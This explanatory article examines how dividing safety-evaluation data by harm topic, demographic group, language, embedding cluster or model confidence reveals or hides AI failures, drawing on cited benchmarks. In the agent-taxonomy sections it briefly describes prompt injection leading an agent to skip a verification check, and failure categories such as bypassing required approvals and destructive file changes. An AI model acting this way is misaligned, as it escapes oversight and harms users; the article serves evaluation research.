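# How the Way Test Data Is Divided Determines Which AI Safety Failures Are Found

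## Why an average hides failures, and when a slice shows them

A safety evaluation measures how often an AI model produces harmful output. A tester sends the model a set of inputs, mostly text prompts asking for things it should refuse or handle with care, and a grader decides which responses are unsafe. The grader may be a person, a small purpose-built classifier, or another language model working from written criteria. The share of responses marked unsafe is called the unsafe rate, and most people look at this figure when they compare models.

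How closely automated grading matches human judgement depends a good deal on the grader. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected human judgements on 236 responses and compared them with the judgements of automated graders. Agreement ranged from 69% for the weakest classifier to 95% for a language model that had a separate list of criteria for each prompt.

An unsafe rate is also an average, and models with similar averages can fail in different places. Li and colleagues tested three models with overall unsafe rates between 18.6% and 20.9%, but on prompts about radiological and nuclear harm, their rates ranged from 11.6% to 26.0%. Even for a single model, a steady average gives little information about where the failures are. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave 5,694 safety prompts to a small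 open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, five times each and then, in a separate run, 150 times each. The unsafe rate barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response doubled, from 771 to 1,554.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The model's overall score was 0.87, on a scale where 1 means it ranks every sick patient above every healthy one and 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for patients without one. A chest drain is the usual treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model did worse on untreated patients, whose lives were at risk. The overall score hid this because four in five of the collapsed lungs in the test had a drain.

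"Collapsed lungs without a drain" is a slice, a subset of the evaluation inputs that share a stated property. The slicing axis is the property used to divide the inputs, here the presence of a drain. A failure group is the set of inputs on which the model fails unusually often for one shared reason, whether or not anyone has labelled the group. Such groups are worth looking for because a single error is often a sign of a wider pattern, as *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) points out. Because the tester chooses the slices but the failure groups depend on the model, the two may not match. In the X-ray case, they matched only after a radiologist had reviewed the errors and labelled the drains.

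Testers of language models divide test data along five main kinds of axis. The most familiar is harm topic, usually taken from a taxonomy, which is a list of harm categories fixed before testing. The second is who is asking, whom the request concerns, and what language or dialect it is in. The third is the model's confidence, the probability it gives its own output. Testers rank inputs by confidence and compare the top of the ranking with the bottom. The fourth is similarity between inputs. Clustering represents inputs as embeddings, vectors that lie close together when an encoder treats the inputs as similar, and makes each group of neighbours a slice. The fifth is the model's recorded errors, which an algorithm called a slice discovery method uses to search for coherent subsets of the data with high failure rates.

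### The arithmetic of a slice

Suppose one failure group makes up a share *q* of the test set. The model fails at rate *f* on inputs in the group and at a lower background rate *b* on all others. A tester draws a slice of *n* inputs. The slice's purity, *p*, is the share of those inputs that belong to the failure group.

The slice then holds *pn* inputs that fail at rate *f* and (1 − *p*)*n* that fail at rate *b*. Adding the expected failures and dividing by *n* gives the slice's failure rate:

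slice rate = *pf* + (1 − *p*)*b* = *b* + *p*(*f* − *b*)

The whole test set is simply a slice with purity *q*, so its rate is *b* + *q*(*f* − *b*). Lift is a slice's failure rate minus the rate one compares it with. Over the whole set, it comes to:

lift = (*p* − *q*)(*f* − *b*)

The factor *f* − *b* depends on the model and the failure group, while *p* − *q* depends on how the tester drew the slice. Only *p* − *q* can change when the tester chooses a different axis. When *p* equals *q*, the lift is zero, however badly the model behaves inside the group. An axis therefore reveals a failure only if the failure group makes up a larger share of some slice than of the whole test set. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also uses purity to evaluate search algorithms, counting a known slice as found when a large enough share of the inputs an algorithm returns belong to it.

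Lift figures from different papers may not be directly comparable, because the papers use different baselines. *GH-ESD* (2025) describes the traditional test for an error slice as a comparison with the average over the whole test set. Eyuboglu and colleagues compare a slice with the inputs outside it, which always gives a larger gap. If the slice makes up a share *s* of the test set, its lift over the inputs outside it is its lift over the whole set divided by 1 − *s*.

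A slice's failure rate can be compared with the rate on the questions outside it or on the whole set, and the choice matters more when the slice is large. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, asked a model 160 questions about codes in linked tables, and it got 102 right. It was wrong on 65% of the half that needed a long chain of lookups and on 7.5% of the other half. The long-chain half therefore has a lift of 57.5 percentage points over the questions outside it, but 28.75 points over the whole set. Broadwater and Broadwater use "lift" for a ratio of two rates, so their lift of 2.54 means a failure rate about two and a half times as high.

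### A test of 2,000 prompts

Suppose 40 of the 2,000 prompts in a test (*q* = 2%) form a failure group. The model gives an unsafe response to 60% of those 40 (*f*) and to 4% of the rest (*b*), so the overall unsafe rate is 4% + 0.02 × 56%, or 5.12%. A tester who sees only that number has no reason to suspect a failure group, although the 40 prompts produce nearly a quarter of the expected failures.

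The tester now slices the same responses by topic, language, embedding cluster and model confidence. Each of the ten topics has 200 prompts, four of them from the failure group. All 40 prompts in the failure group are in one language, and only ten other prompts are in that language. One embedding cluster of 100 prompts contains 30 of the group. The model is mostly confident when it fails on these prompts, so the least confident fifth of the test set contains only four of them.

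| Slice | Prompts | From the failure group | Purity | Unsafe rate | Lift over the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole set | 2,000 | 40 | 2% | 5.12% | 0 |
| Any one topic | 200 | 4 | 2% | 5.12% | 0 |
| The language | 50 | 40 | 80% | 48.8% | +43.68 points |
| The cluster | 100 | 30 | 30% | 20.8% | +15.68 points |
| Least confident fifth | 400 | 4 | 1% | 4.56% | −0.56 points |

The topic table would look reassuring because every row would show the same rate. It would look almost as reassuring if the model failed on all 40 prompts, since each topic would then show 5.92%. For this failure, the confidence ranking is misleading because it directs the tester to a slice that is slightly safer than average. The language slice reveals the problem immediately. The cluster also reveals it, but less clearly, because seven in ten of its prompts are unrelated to the failure. Someone reading through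 them would have to work out what the other three in ten have in common.

These are expected rates, and the results of a real run would vary around them. A topic of 200 prompts should produce about ten unsafe responses, give or take three, so one topic might well come out at 7% and another at 3.5% by chance. A tester with only the topic table could easily spend a week investigating that difference.

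The overall rate also depends on *q*, which is partly a result of how the tester happened to assemble the test. If the 2,000 prompts included 80 of this kind instead of 40, the same model would score 6.24%. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, found this sensitivity in a study of 19 question-answering benchmarks. They grouped each benchmark's questions by how similarly a model responded to them, then removed some questions from the over-represented groups. Accuracy changed significantly on the benchmarks where performance had been uneven across groups, and stayed fairly stable on the others.

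Real failures can be as lopsided as the invented ones. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school arithmetic problems by swapping the names, objects and numbers. In one problem, a juggler has some balls, a fraction of them are golf balls, a fraction of the golf balls are blue, and the model must count the blue golf balls. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, on its low reasoning setting, got fewer than one version in 500 wrong, and about 82% of its failures came from versions where the blue fraction was 2/7. That fraction can take 31 values, so the slice holds roughly 3% of the inputs and fails at about 25 times the overall rate. Slicing the same failures by the juggler's name or by the venue shows them spread almost evenly.

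This demonstrates the purity formula very clearly, though it concerns arithmetic errors and small models. Kim and colleagues also scored the majority answer over many attempts, which filters out occasional errors and makes the remaining failures look more concentrated. The pattern was less clear on a problem about popcorn that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite got wrong 2.6% of the time, where no single parameter accounted for many of the errors.

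The formulas assume that the background failure rate is the same everywhere, and it seldom is. Suppose the model ordinarily failed on 8% of the least confident fifth of the prompts and 4% of the rest. That slice would then show a failure rate of 8.52%, against 5.91% overall, and the tester would be right to report a problem there. But it would be a different problem from the one in the failure group, where 36 of the 40 prompts would still lie outside the slice. A high slice rate is evidence of some failure, but the tester has to read the inputs to find out which one.

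Errors in grading and labelling mostly shrink lift. If a grader misses a share *m* of the unsafe responses and wrongly flags a share *a* of the safe ones, at the same rates in every slice, every lift is multiplied by 1 − *m* − *a*. If it misses 20% and wrongly flags 5%, the language slice's lift drops from 43.68 points to about 33. A grader that does worse in one language than in another is more dangerous because it can create a lift where the model has no fault. Putting prompts in the wrong slice lowers purity instead. *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* explains the same effect in epidemiological studies of individuals, where errors in recording who was exposed to a hazard pull the result towards no difference if they are unrelated to who fell ill.

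### Three ways to miss a failure

A failure may escape an evaluation because no test input triggers it. In the notation above, *q* is zero in the test set but not in the world, so regrouping the results cannot reveal the failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. If a failure group makes up one in 10,000 real queries, a random sample of 2,000 will miss it entirely about 82% of the time. Jones and colleagues add that real users may also send different kinds of queries from those in the test, a problem that a larger sample of the same kind would not fix.

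A test can include a prompt that can cause a failure and still miss the failure, because language models choose their words partly at random. If a prompt causes a failure 1% of the time, five attempts will all produce safe responses about 95% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. When the model always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

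Grader errors could inflate that figure. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would put it at 63% from false alarms alone. But the same grader, over the same number of samples, found a harmful response to only 17.9% of the requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B. Its false alarms would have to be far more common on Llama's output to explain most of the result. Evaluators can find failures missed in this way by testing new inputs or sampling more responses to the old ones.

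A failure may also be present in the results but stay hidden because the axis spreads it evenly over the slices, as happens with the ten topics and the juggler's name. More data of the same kind won't reveal it. With 20,000 prompts in the same proportions, the topic rates would settle closer to 5.12%. The tester would grow more confident, correctly, that topic makes no difference, but might also grow more confident, wrongly, that the model has no concentrated weakness. Only dividing the results along another axis will reveal the failure, and the tester can usually do this with the responses already collected.

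The tester may also have the right slice but too few prompts in it to judge. If the language slice had only five prompts, four of them from the failure group, its purity would still be 80% and its expected rate still 48.8%, or two or three unsafe responses. But among 200 five-prompt slices with nothing wrong in them, about three will show two or more unsafe responses by chance, and the tester could not tell this slice from those. Moderate differences are hard to establish even with far more data. In simulations of audits with 115 to 160 examples, the procedure that Repantis and colleagues propose confirmed a real 15-point gap less than a tenth of the time.

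Small slices can also suggest weaknesses that don't exist. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) divides its tests into categories it calls "mechanisms". It compares each model's overall score on multi-turn conversations with its average on its two weakest mechanisms, and finds a median gap of 0.73 scale points across 13 models. Some of that gap would appear even if a model were equally good at every mechanism, because the two lowest of several noisy scores always fall below the mean. Testing the model on more prompts, written for the suspect slice after it has been singled out, will show whether the weakness is real or due to chance.

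## Slicing by harm topic

A typical safety evaluation reports a separate unsafe rate for each harm topic, such as weapons, self-harm or fraud. The list of topics is a taxonomy. In a top-down taxonomy, the categories come from laws, policies and expert opinion, and testers then write prompts to fit them. In a bottom-up taxonomy, people start with records of things that went wrong, such as incident reports or users' complaints, and sort them into categories. Many AI safety taxonomies are top-down, as Kong (2026) notes in *Child Safety in Generative AI*.

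### From laws to prompts

DiagSafe, the benchmark behind Li and colleagues' comparison of three models in the last section, is a good example of the top-down method because each step of its construction is documented. It draws on public safety documents from several jurisdictions, including the EU AI Act, the United Nations drug-control conventions and China's basic safety requirements for generative AI services, as well as company policies and earlier taxonomies. These sources yielded 204 separate provisions, which an AI agent merged and expanded into labels. Safety experts then checked that each label had a traceable source and a clear boundary, and removed labels unrelated to safety.

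The result has three levels, with 11 broad categories, 34 subcategories and 84 labels. The "privacy violations" category, for example, has a subcategory for disclosing personal information, which includes a label for financial details. Each label has a written specification with a definition, the principles behind it, the behaviours that violate it and the behaviours it permits. The list of permitted behaviours prevents false alarms, so a model can explain a drug's legal status, for instance, without failing the test on drugs.

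A language model then wrote prompts from each specification, and a second pass graded them and rewrote the poor ones. Human experts reviewed four prompts per label and accepted 324 of the 336. Another model wrote a rubric for each prompt, averaging 4.5 yes-or-no questions about specific harms, each with its own exemptions. A response counts as unsafe if the grader answers yes to at least one question and no exemption applies.

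DiagSafe has 3,489 prompts, an average of about 317 per broad category, 103 per subcategory and 42 per label. The number of prompts in each group limits how finely the results can be broken down, and Li and colleagues publish rates only for broad categories and subcategories.

### What finer categories reveal

The three models with similar overall rates were Kimi-K2.6, MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Their results by topic look like this, with subcategories marked by a dash:

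| Topic | Kimi-K2.6 | MiniMax-M3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Widest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 18.6% | 18.9% | 20.9% | 2.3 points |
| Crime and violence | 25.3% | 25.0% | 25.2% | 0.3 points |
| – Violent crimes | 18.8% | 20.6% | 26.7% | 7.9 points |
| – Animal welfare and regulated activities | 39.5% | 36.8% | 31.2% | 8.3 points |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and explosives | 16.1% | 18.8% | 13.7% | 5.1 points |
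| – Radiological and nuclear | 17.8% | 26.0% | 11.6% | 14.4 points |

The three models have similar rates on crime and violence. Within that category, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the highest rate on violent crimes and the lowest on animal welfare, a subcategory that also includes gambling. These differences largely cancel out when the subcategories are combined. A broad category's rate is an average, so it can hide failures just as the overall rate can.

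The subcategory figures are also much noisier. The radiological and nuclear subcategory has only about 50 prompts, so MiniMax-M3's 26.0% is 13 unsafe responses and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 11.6% is five. If the two sets of responses are independent, this 14.4-point gap has a standard error of about 8 points. It was also the widest gap in any of the 34 subcategories, and the widest of many noisy gaps is usually partly due to chance. The gaps on violent crimes and animal welfare are each less than 1.5 standard errors. Li and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and none of these three differences is reliable enough to act on without more prompts.

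Other differences in the same results are too large to dismiss. Qwen3.6-27B had the lowest overall unsafe rate of the 11 models tested, at 7.8%. It failed on 22.6% of roughly 85 prompts about copyright and on none of roughly 50 about trade secrets. Both topics belong to the intellectual property category, where the model's combined rate was 14.0%. A developer who saw only the combined rate would know that the model had a problem with intellectual property, but might spend half the effort on trade secrets.

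Broad categories are sometimes enough to reveal a difference that the overall unsafe rate hides. Gemma-4-31B was clearly worse than Kimi-K2.6 overall, with an unsafe rate of 27.4% against 18.6%, but it did better in the category that covers weapons of mass destruction, with 6.4% against 16.1%. That category has over 200 prompts, and the gap is more than three standard errors. The overall ranking would mislead someone choosing a model for a chemistry service.

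A sensible procedure is to start with the broad categories, where the counts are large, and then look at the subcategories within each one, even if the category seems unremarkable. A striking result in a subcategory is a reason to write more prompts for it. The section on test budgets covers how many prompts each category needs.

### What the topic table hides

Nearly a third of DiagSafe's prompts (1,088) place a harmful request inside an ordinary-looking task, such as writing, translation or planning. Li and colleagues made them by rewriting direct requests from the rest of the benchmark, changing the form but keeping the harmful intent. The 11 models' unsafe rates on these prompts were 1.9 to 8.4 times their rates on the other prompts, with a median of 5.3, and eight models exceeded 40%. Li and colleagues suggest that following instructions and refusing harmful requests may be competing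 aims in training, so that a detailed brief strengthens instruction-following and weakens refusal.

A table of results by topic does not show this weakness, because every topic contains some of these tasks. Kimi-K2.6's unsafe rate on suicide and self-harm was 13.0% overall, but 40.0% on these tasks and 2.8% on the other prompts. A developer who saw only the 13.0% might well add training examples about self-harm. But the same jump appears in every other topic, so it would be more useful to change how the model handles tasks in general.

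The multiplier is an imperfect measure of the task format's effect. The other 2,401 prompts include multi-turn conversations and conventional jailbreaks, which are standard wordings meant to get past a model's safeguards. The rewriting process also rejected tasks in which the harmful request had become too mild. Comparing each task with the direct request it came from would better isolate the effect of the format.

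Tasks also distort comparisons between topics, because they make up a larger share of some topics than of others. Kimi-K2.6 did worse on crime and violence (25.3%) than on misinformation (17.3%), but almost all of that difference comes from the mix of prompts. The published rates imply that tasks make up nearly two in five of the crime prompts and just over one in five of the misinformation prompts. The model did slightly better on crime tasks than on misinformation tasks (54.6% against 58.8%), and slightly worse on the other crime prompts than on the other misinformation prompts (6.9% against 5.9%). If both topics had the same share of tasks as the whole benchmark, their rates would be about 21.7% for crime and 22.3% for misinformation.

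Differences in difficulty cause the same problem and are harder to correct. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested ten topics with 25 prompts each. The average share of safe responses was 95.7% for misinformation and 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. The example misinformation prompts include asking whether the Earth is flat and whether NASA staged the moon landing, and a model passes by giving the well-known answer. For some other topics, Contreras supplied extra instructions or examples to make the prompts harder. The scores therefore reflect the prompts as much as the models' strengths. Comparing several models on one topic is safer than comparing several topics for one model, because all the models receive the same prompts.

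Prompts on any topic can also differ in conversation length. In DiagSafe's multi-turn prompts, where the harmful intent emerges gradually, the unsafe rate rose with each turn. Li and colleagues conclude that an established conversation weakens a model's resistance. However, they had instructed the prompt generator to make the user's requests escalate, so the later turns also ask for worse things, and their data do not separate the two explanations. Under either explanation, a test made up of single questions would miss the effect. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 68% rely on isolated, single-turn exchanges.

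Evaluators can fix all of these problems by recording each prompt's form as well as its topic, and reporting the rates for each form within each topic. DiagSafe records form, which is why the problem is visible. It also records language, and most models did slightly worse in Chinese than in English.

### Failures that have no category

A harm that is missing from the taxonomy is harder to find, because the tester has written no prompts for it. The grader's criteria will probably omit it too, so even if a prompt under another heading elicited the harm, the grader would find no match in its list of prohibited content and mark the response safe.

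*Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) found a gap of this sort in 17 safety taxonomies, benchmarks and policies. It classified the published definitions of 174 categories by what they describe. Of these, 104 describe the model's output, 25 describe the user's intent, and 15 describe the user's own situation or the effect on the user. The other 30 were too vague to classify.

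They then looked at where the harm came from in the 15 categories about users. In ten, the source was the AI system, as when a child becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot. One category covered harm that users might do to themselves, two covered users giving away personal information, and two did not specify a source. None covered a child who tells a chatbot that someone else is hurting them. Child abuse appears often in these taxonomies, but as something a model must not depict or assist. DiagSafe was not among the 17, but its six child-safety labels follow the same pattern. They cover sexual content, exploitation, grooming and the encouragement of harmful behaviour.

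Egal and Taskin wrote five short scenarios based on research into how children disclose abuse, and tested six consumer chatbots on them. They graded the 30 responses on a four-level scale. No response reached the top level, which required an open, non-leading follow-up question of the kind that people who interview children recommend. All six chatbots recognised the harm when a child reported the abuse of a named friend and asked how to keep it secret, but they did much worse when a child mentioned their own injury in passing while asking for help with homework.

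Thirty responses are too few to estimate a failure rate for any chatbot, and the experiment cannot show that the missing category caused the poor responses. It does show that a model could do well on all 17 lists and still handle these conversations badly. Adding a category would not be simple, because children often complain about their parents for ordinary reasons and a sensitive detector would raise many false alarms. Most safety classifiers are also meant to block messages, which would be the wrong response to a real disclosure.

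Few benchmarks could have revealed the gap by accident. Yu and colleagues sorted their 210 benchmarks by whether people were aware of the risks being tested and how well they understood them. They classified 170 as testing known risks in predetermined ways and 33 as designed to find new examples of risks people already anticipate. Five tested for problems already known in machine learning, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data, that safety testers usually overlook. Only two were designed to find risks that nobody had foreseen. Yu and colleagues call their counts indicative, but most of the benchmarks would still test known risks in predetermined ways even if a modest number were misclassified.

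Bottom-up taxonomies are one way to look for missing categories. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) built one from Reddit posts. They started with 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and used a language model to pick out 575,000 that described harms or worries involving AI. The model extracted short descriptions of the problems, such as "API token leaks", merged similar ones until about 43,000 remained, and organised the 20,000 most common into 12 categories and 47 subcategories.

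Rowe and colleagues compared their taxonomy with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a list that experts compiled from existing research. The taxonomy fully covered 13 of the repository's 24 entries, partly covered eight and missed three. It also contained harms that the repository lacked. Some users grieved when a company withdrew or changed an AI companion. About 8,500 posts fell into this subcategory, with peaks when OpenAI replaced or retired GPT-4o. Delivery drivers and other gig workers complained about unpredictable pay algorithms, and office workers complained about managers who imposed AI tools that were not ready.

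The Reddit taxonomy has no entry for the concentration of power, and its entries on cyberattacks do not mention weapons development. Rowe and colleagues found some relevant posts, but too few to justify a category. Their method makes such omissions likely because it discards more than half of the merged descriptions for being uncommon. Reddit users are also disproportionately young, male and American, and mostly write about their own experiences. In a check of 100 posts, about three in ten of those the filter had accepted were not really about AI harms.

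The choice of records strongly affects which harms are found. Kong compiled a taxonomy of risks to children from expert guidelines, then searched two databases of AI incidents for anything the experts had missed. Most of the 90 relevant incidents fitted the existing categories, which Kong attributes to the databases' focus on extreme cases. People seldom report everyday problems as incidents, though they may often discuss them in forums.

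Kong's test of Llama Guard, a family of classifiers that Meta trained to flag unsafe content, shows how classifiers can miss unsafe prompts when their list of categories omits the topic. The test used 65 unsafe prompts about education, more than half of them about cheating, and the three classifiers each caught between 48% and 51%. Llama Guard 3's published list of 14 categories does not include academic dishonesty. It is debatable whether requests for help cheating on an exam belong in the same evaluation as requests for a weapon, but a school would want to know that the classifiers often miss them.

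### The case for a fixed list

Despite their gaps, fixed taxonomies make results comparable over time, a benefit testers would lose if they worked only from whatever users report. After their main study, Li and colleagues ran five newer models through DiagSafe with the same prompts and grader. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had an unsafe rate of 18.5%, compared with 29.9% for its predecessor, V4-Flash. Kimi-K3 had a rate of 26.8%, compared with 18.6% for Kimi-K2.6, so the newer model was less safe on this test. Neither comparison would mean much if the categories had changed between releases.

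A list drawn from law also gives the results an outside justification. A company can show a regulator which rule lies behind a category, and the regulator can object if a rule has no category. But Yu and colleagues found that only 79 of the 210 benchmarks based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard.

The strongest reason for fixed lists is that some of the worst harms are rare. Yu and colleagues cite an estimate, based on a large collection of real chatbot conversations, that about five queries in 10,000 concern self-harm. A random sample of 2,000 queries would contain about one. Requests for serious help with a nuclear weapon must be even rarer, and a tester who waited for them to appear in user traffic might have nothing to test until it was too late. With a fixed list of harms, the tester can write 50 such prompts in advance.

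The drawback is that the resulting unsafe rates do not reflect how often failures occur in use. Yu and colleagues report that Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 15.2% of test prompts about sexual content and 2.2% of those about self-harm, a sevenfold difference. Sexual content is also over 100 times as common as self-harm in real conversations. Multiplying these ratios suggests about 800 times as many failures involving sexual content as self-harm, if real queries resemble the test prompts. That estimate would help a company plan its moderation staff, but it would be a poor guide to safety priorities because it doesn't account for how serious each failure is. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity.

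A test set can have a category for a rare harm and still cover that harm poorly. A language model drafted DiagSafe's label specifications, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the specifications may miss rare, emerging or highly local forms of harm. A bottom-up search can help by suggesting both new categories and new prompts for existing ones.

Groups that test AI agents, which use software tools and act on a user's behalf, each make their own list of harm topics, and their results can disagree. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, examined 40 agent-safety benchmarks and found inconsistent threat models and incompatible measures. They then ran 12 models on four benchmarks covering three kinds of risk and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 when rankings agree perfectly. W was 0.10, below the average of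 0.25 expected from four unrelated rankings, so a model's rank on one benchmark did not usefully predict its rank on the others. The benchmarks differed in both method and topic, and the experiment does not show how much each contributed to the disagreement.

### Separate labels for cause, behaviour and harm

Agent failures are also hard to sort into a single list of topics. *AgentDoG* (2026), which describes a model for detecting unsafe agent behaviour, points out that existing taxonomies often list "prompt injection" next to "unauthorized access". Prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads, is a source of risk, while unauthorized access is something an agent does. One incident can involve both, so a tester who must choose one topic will leave the incident out of the other slice.

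*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving each unsafe record three labels: the risk source, or where the danger entered (eight categories); the failure mode, or what the agent did wrong (14 categories); and the real-world harm (ten categories). In one example, hidden instructions lead an agent to skip a check and post an unverified summary to a chat service. A tester using a topic list might file this under misinformation. With three labels, the tester can also count it as an injection failure and a failure to verify, and may find that one missing check accounts for harms in several topics.

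ATBench contains 1,000 synthetic records of agents at work, 497 of them unsafe. It is designed to test graders, so it doesn't estimate how often agents misbehave. The unsafe records average about 62 per risk source and 36 per failure mode, which is enough to slice by one type of label at a time. Combining all three types of label would give 1,120 possible slices, more than twice the number of unsafe records.

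Assigning the labels is difficult. GPT-5.4 scored 76.7% on separating safe from unsafe records, using a measure that combines missed failures and false alarms. On the unsafe records, it chose the right risk source 33.6% of the time, the right harm 30.2% and the right failure mode 13.5%. Some failure modes are hard to tell apart, and human annotators agreed on the failure mode only 67.3% of the time. GPT-5.4 was right about 73.8% of the cases that began with a malicious user, but almost none in which a tool itself was malicious. In one such case, the graders tended to blame a more familiar source, such as unreliable information or the user. An evaluation that relied on these labels would overcount failures in the familiar slices and could miss a problem with tools.

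The three-part scheme can also be extended to cover particular kinds of agent. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) keeps the three labels and adds categories beneath them. For OpenClaw, an agent that works across applications and remembers earlier sessions, the additions include bypassing a required approval. For OpenAI's coding agent Codex, they include malicious instructions hidden in a code repository and destructive changes to the user's files. The older categories remain, with more specific definitions, so a tester can still compare the two agents by source, behaviour and harm while examining the failures unique to each.

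## Slicing by people, language and dialect

A slice labelled "women" or "Hindi speakers" could refer to the people described in the prompts, the users who write them, or the raters who judge the responses. The label is ambiguous unless the tester specifies which group it means, and each choice exposes different failures.

Slicing test data by the group of people described can reveal biased content and show whether a model protects some groups more than others. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that declines to produce stereotypes about Mexican people but lists some about French people. *VISTA* (2026) compares how often six models refused to answer questions about people in images. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of the time for Asian people and 49.1% for Middle Eastern people, while four of the other models refused at most 2.2%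 of the time for any group. Declining to judge strangers by their looks may be the right policy, but a model that does so should apply it equally to every group.

Slicing by user can reveal unequal service. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) paired ordinary factual questions with short biographies of the person asking. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of the time when the biography described a foreigner with little education and limited English, whereas GPT-4 refused 0.03% of the time. An evaluation that counts only unsafe responses would score all of these refusals as successes, so a tester who slices by user also needs to include harmless prompts and measure the refusal rate.

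A model's response can also depend on the combination of the user's identity and the identity of the person described. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) found pairs of groups for which a model refused a request from a member of one group about the other more often than the same request with the roles swapped.

Slicing by rater compares the labels that different groups of people give the same responses. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) describes a conversation in which a user suggests looking for a lynching tree and the chatbot cheerfully offers to wait. Of 104 American raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe, including 36% of the 25 White raters and 70% of the 23 Black raters. That gap is about 2.5 standard errors, but the conversation was chosen as an illustration, so it cannot show how common such gaps are.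 Professional raters can also differ from the public. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), a diverse pool of raters flagged images reflecting social bias that experts had judged safe.

A majority vote would hide these disagreements, but demographic groups explain only some of them. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that raters' individual habits and moral values predict their safety labels better than demographics do, although demographics are much cheaper to collect. Some disagreement is just error. *DICES Dataset* (2023), which has over 2.5 million ratings of 1,340 conversations, lists as a limitation that sincere differences are hard to separate from noise.

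### Comparing groups as they occur

A tester can compare groups as they occur in the data, or keep a prompt fixed and change only the cue to someone's identity. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known example of the first approach, tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. It used 1,270 images of parliamentarians from three African and three Nordic countries, balanced by gender and skin type so that each combination had enough people to assess the systems' accuracy. All three systems did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to 34.7%, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

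Later audits found that other products, including Amazon's, also performed worst on darker-skinned women, as *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) recounts. The cause was harder to establish. One follow-up analysis concluded that skin type itself had very little effect on the classifiers' decisions. People in different groups also differ in hairstyle and in the lighting and setting of their photographs. Comparing naturally occurring groups can show which ones receive more errors, as it did for darker-skinned women, but it cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effect of skin type.

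The mix of prompts is the usual confound with text, as it is with harm topics. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) points out that raw refusal rates can mislead because some groups appear more often in the toxic part of a benchmark and others in the benign part. Llama-3.1-8B still refused 16.3% of the benign prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos.

### Four cells that average to 10%

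In *Gender Shades*, a tester who looked only at gender or only at skin type would still have seen a problem, though a smaller one. In other cases, checking one attribute at a time misses the problem entirely. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a classifier that approves only black men and white women. If the four combinations of race and gender are equally common, it approves half of each gender and half of each race. They call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

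The same thing can happen to an unsafe rate. Suppose a test has 500 prompts in each of four cells:

| | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Group B | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| All | 10% | 10% | 10% |

All 200 failures come from two cells, but every slice by a single attribute has a failure rate of 10%. The two failing cells make up half of the test set and half of each of these slices, so each slice's purity equals the failing cells' overall share and its lift is zero. Crossing the attributes produces slices made up entirely of failing cells, with a failure rate of 20%, a lift of 10 points over the whole set.

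Gaps between subgroups are unlikely to cancel exactly by accident, but efforts to make a system fair can bring them closer to cancelling. A developer who trains a model until its rates match by race and by gender has not constrained the gaps between combinations of race and gender. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that common fairness algorithms often satisfy the constraints on single attributes but leave substantial gaps at the intersections.

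Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 combinations, or about two prompts each in a test of 2,000. Kearns and colleagues also proved that finding the worst-treated subgroup is computationally hard in the worst case, although ordinary learning algorithms worked well enough on a real dataset with 18 protected attributes. A tester also cannot demand equal treatment for every conceivable subgroup, because any imperfect model fails the group made up of exactly the people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only subgroups that a fairly simple rule can describe.

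### Changing only the name

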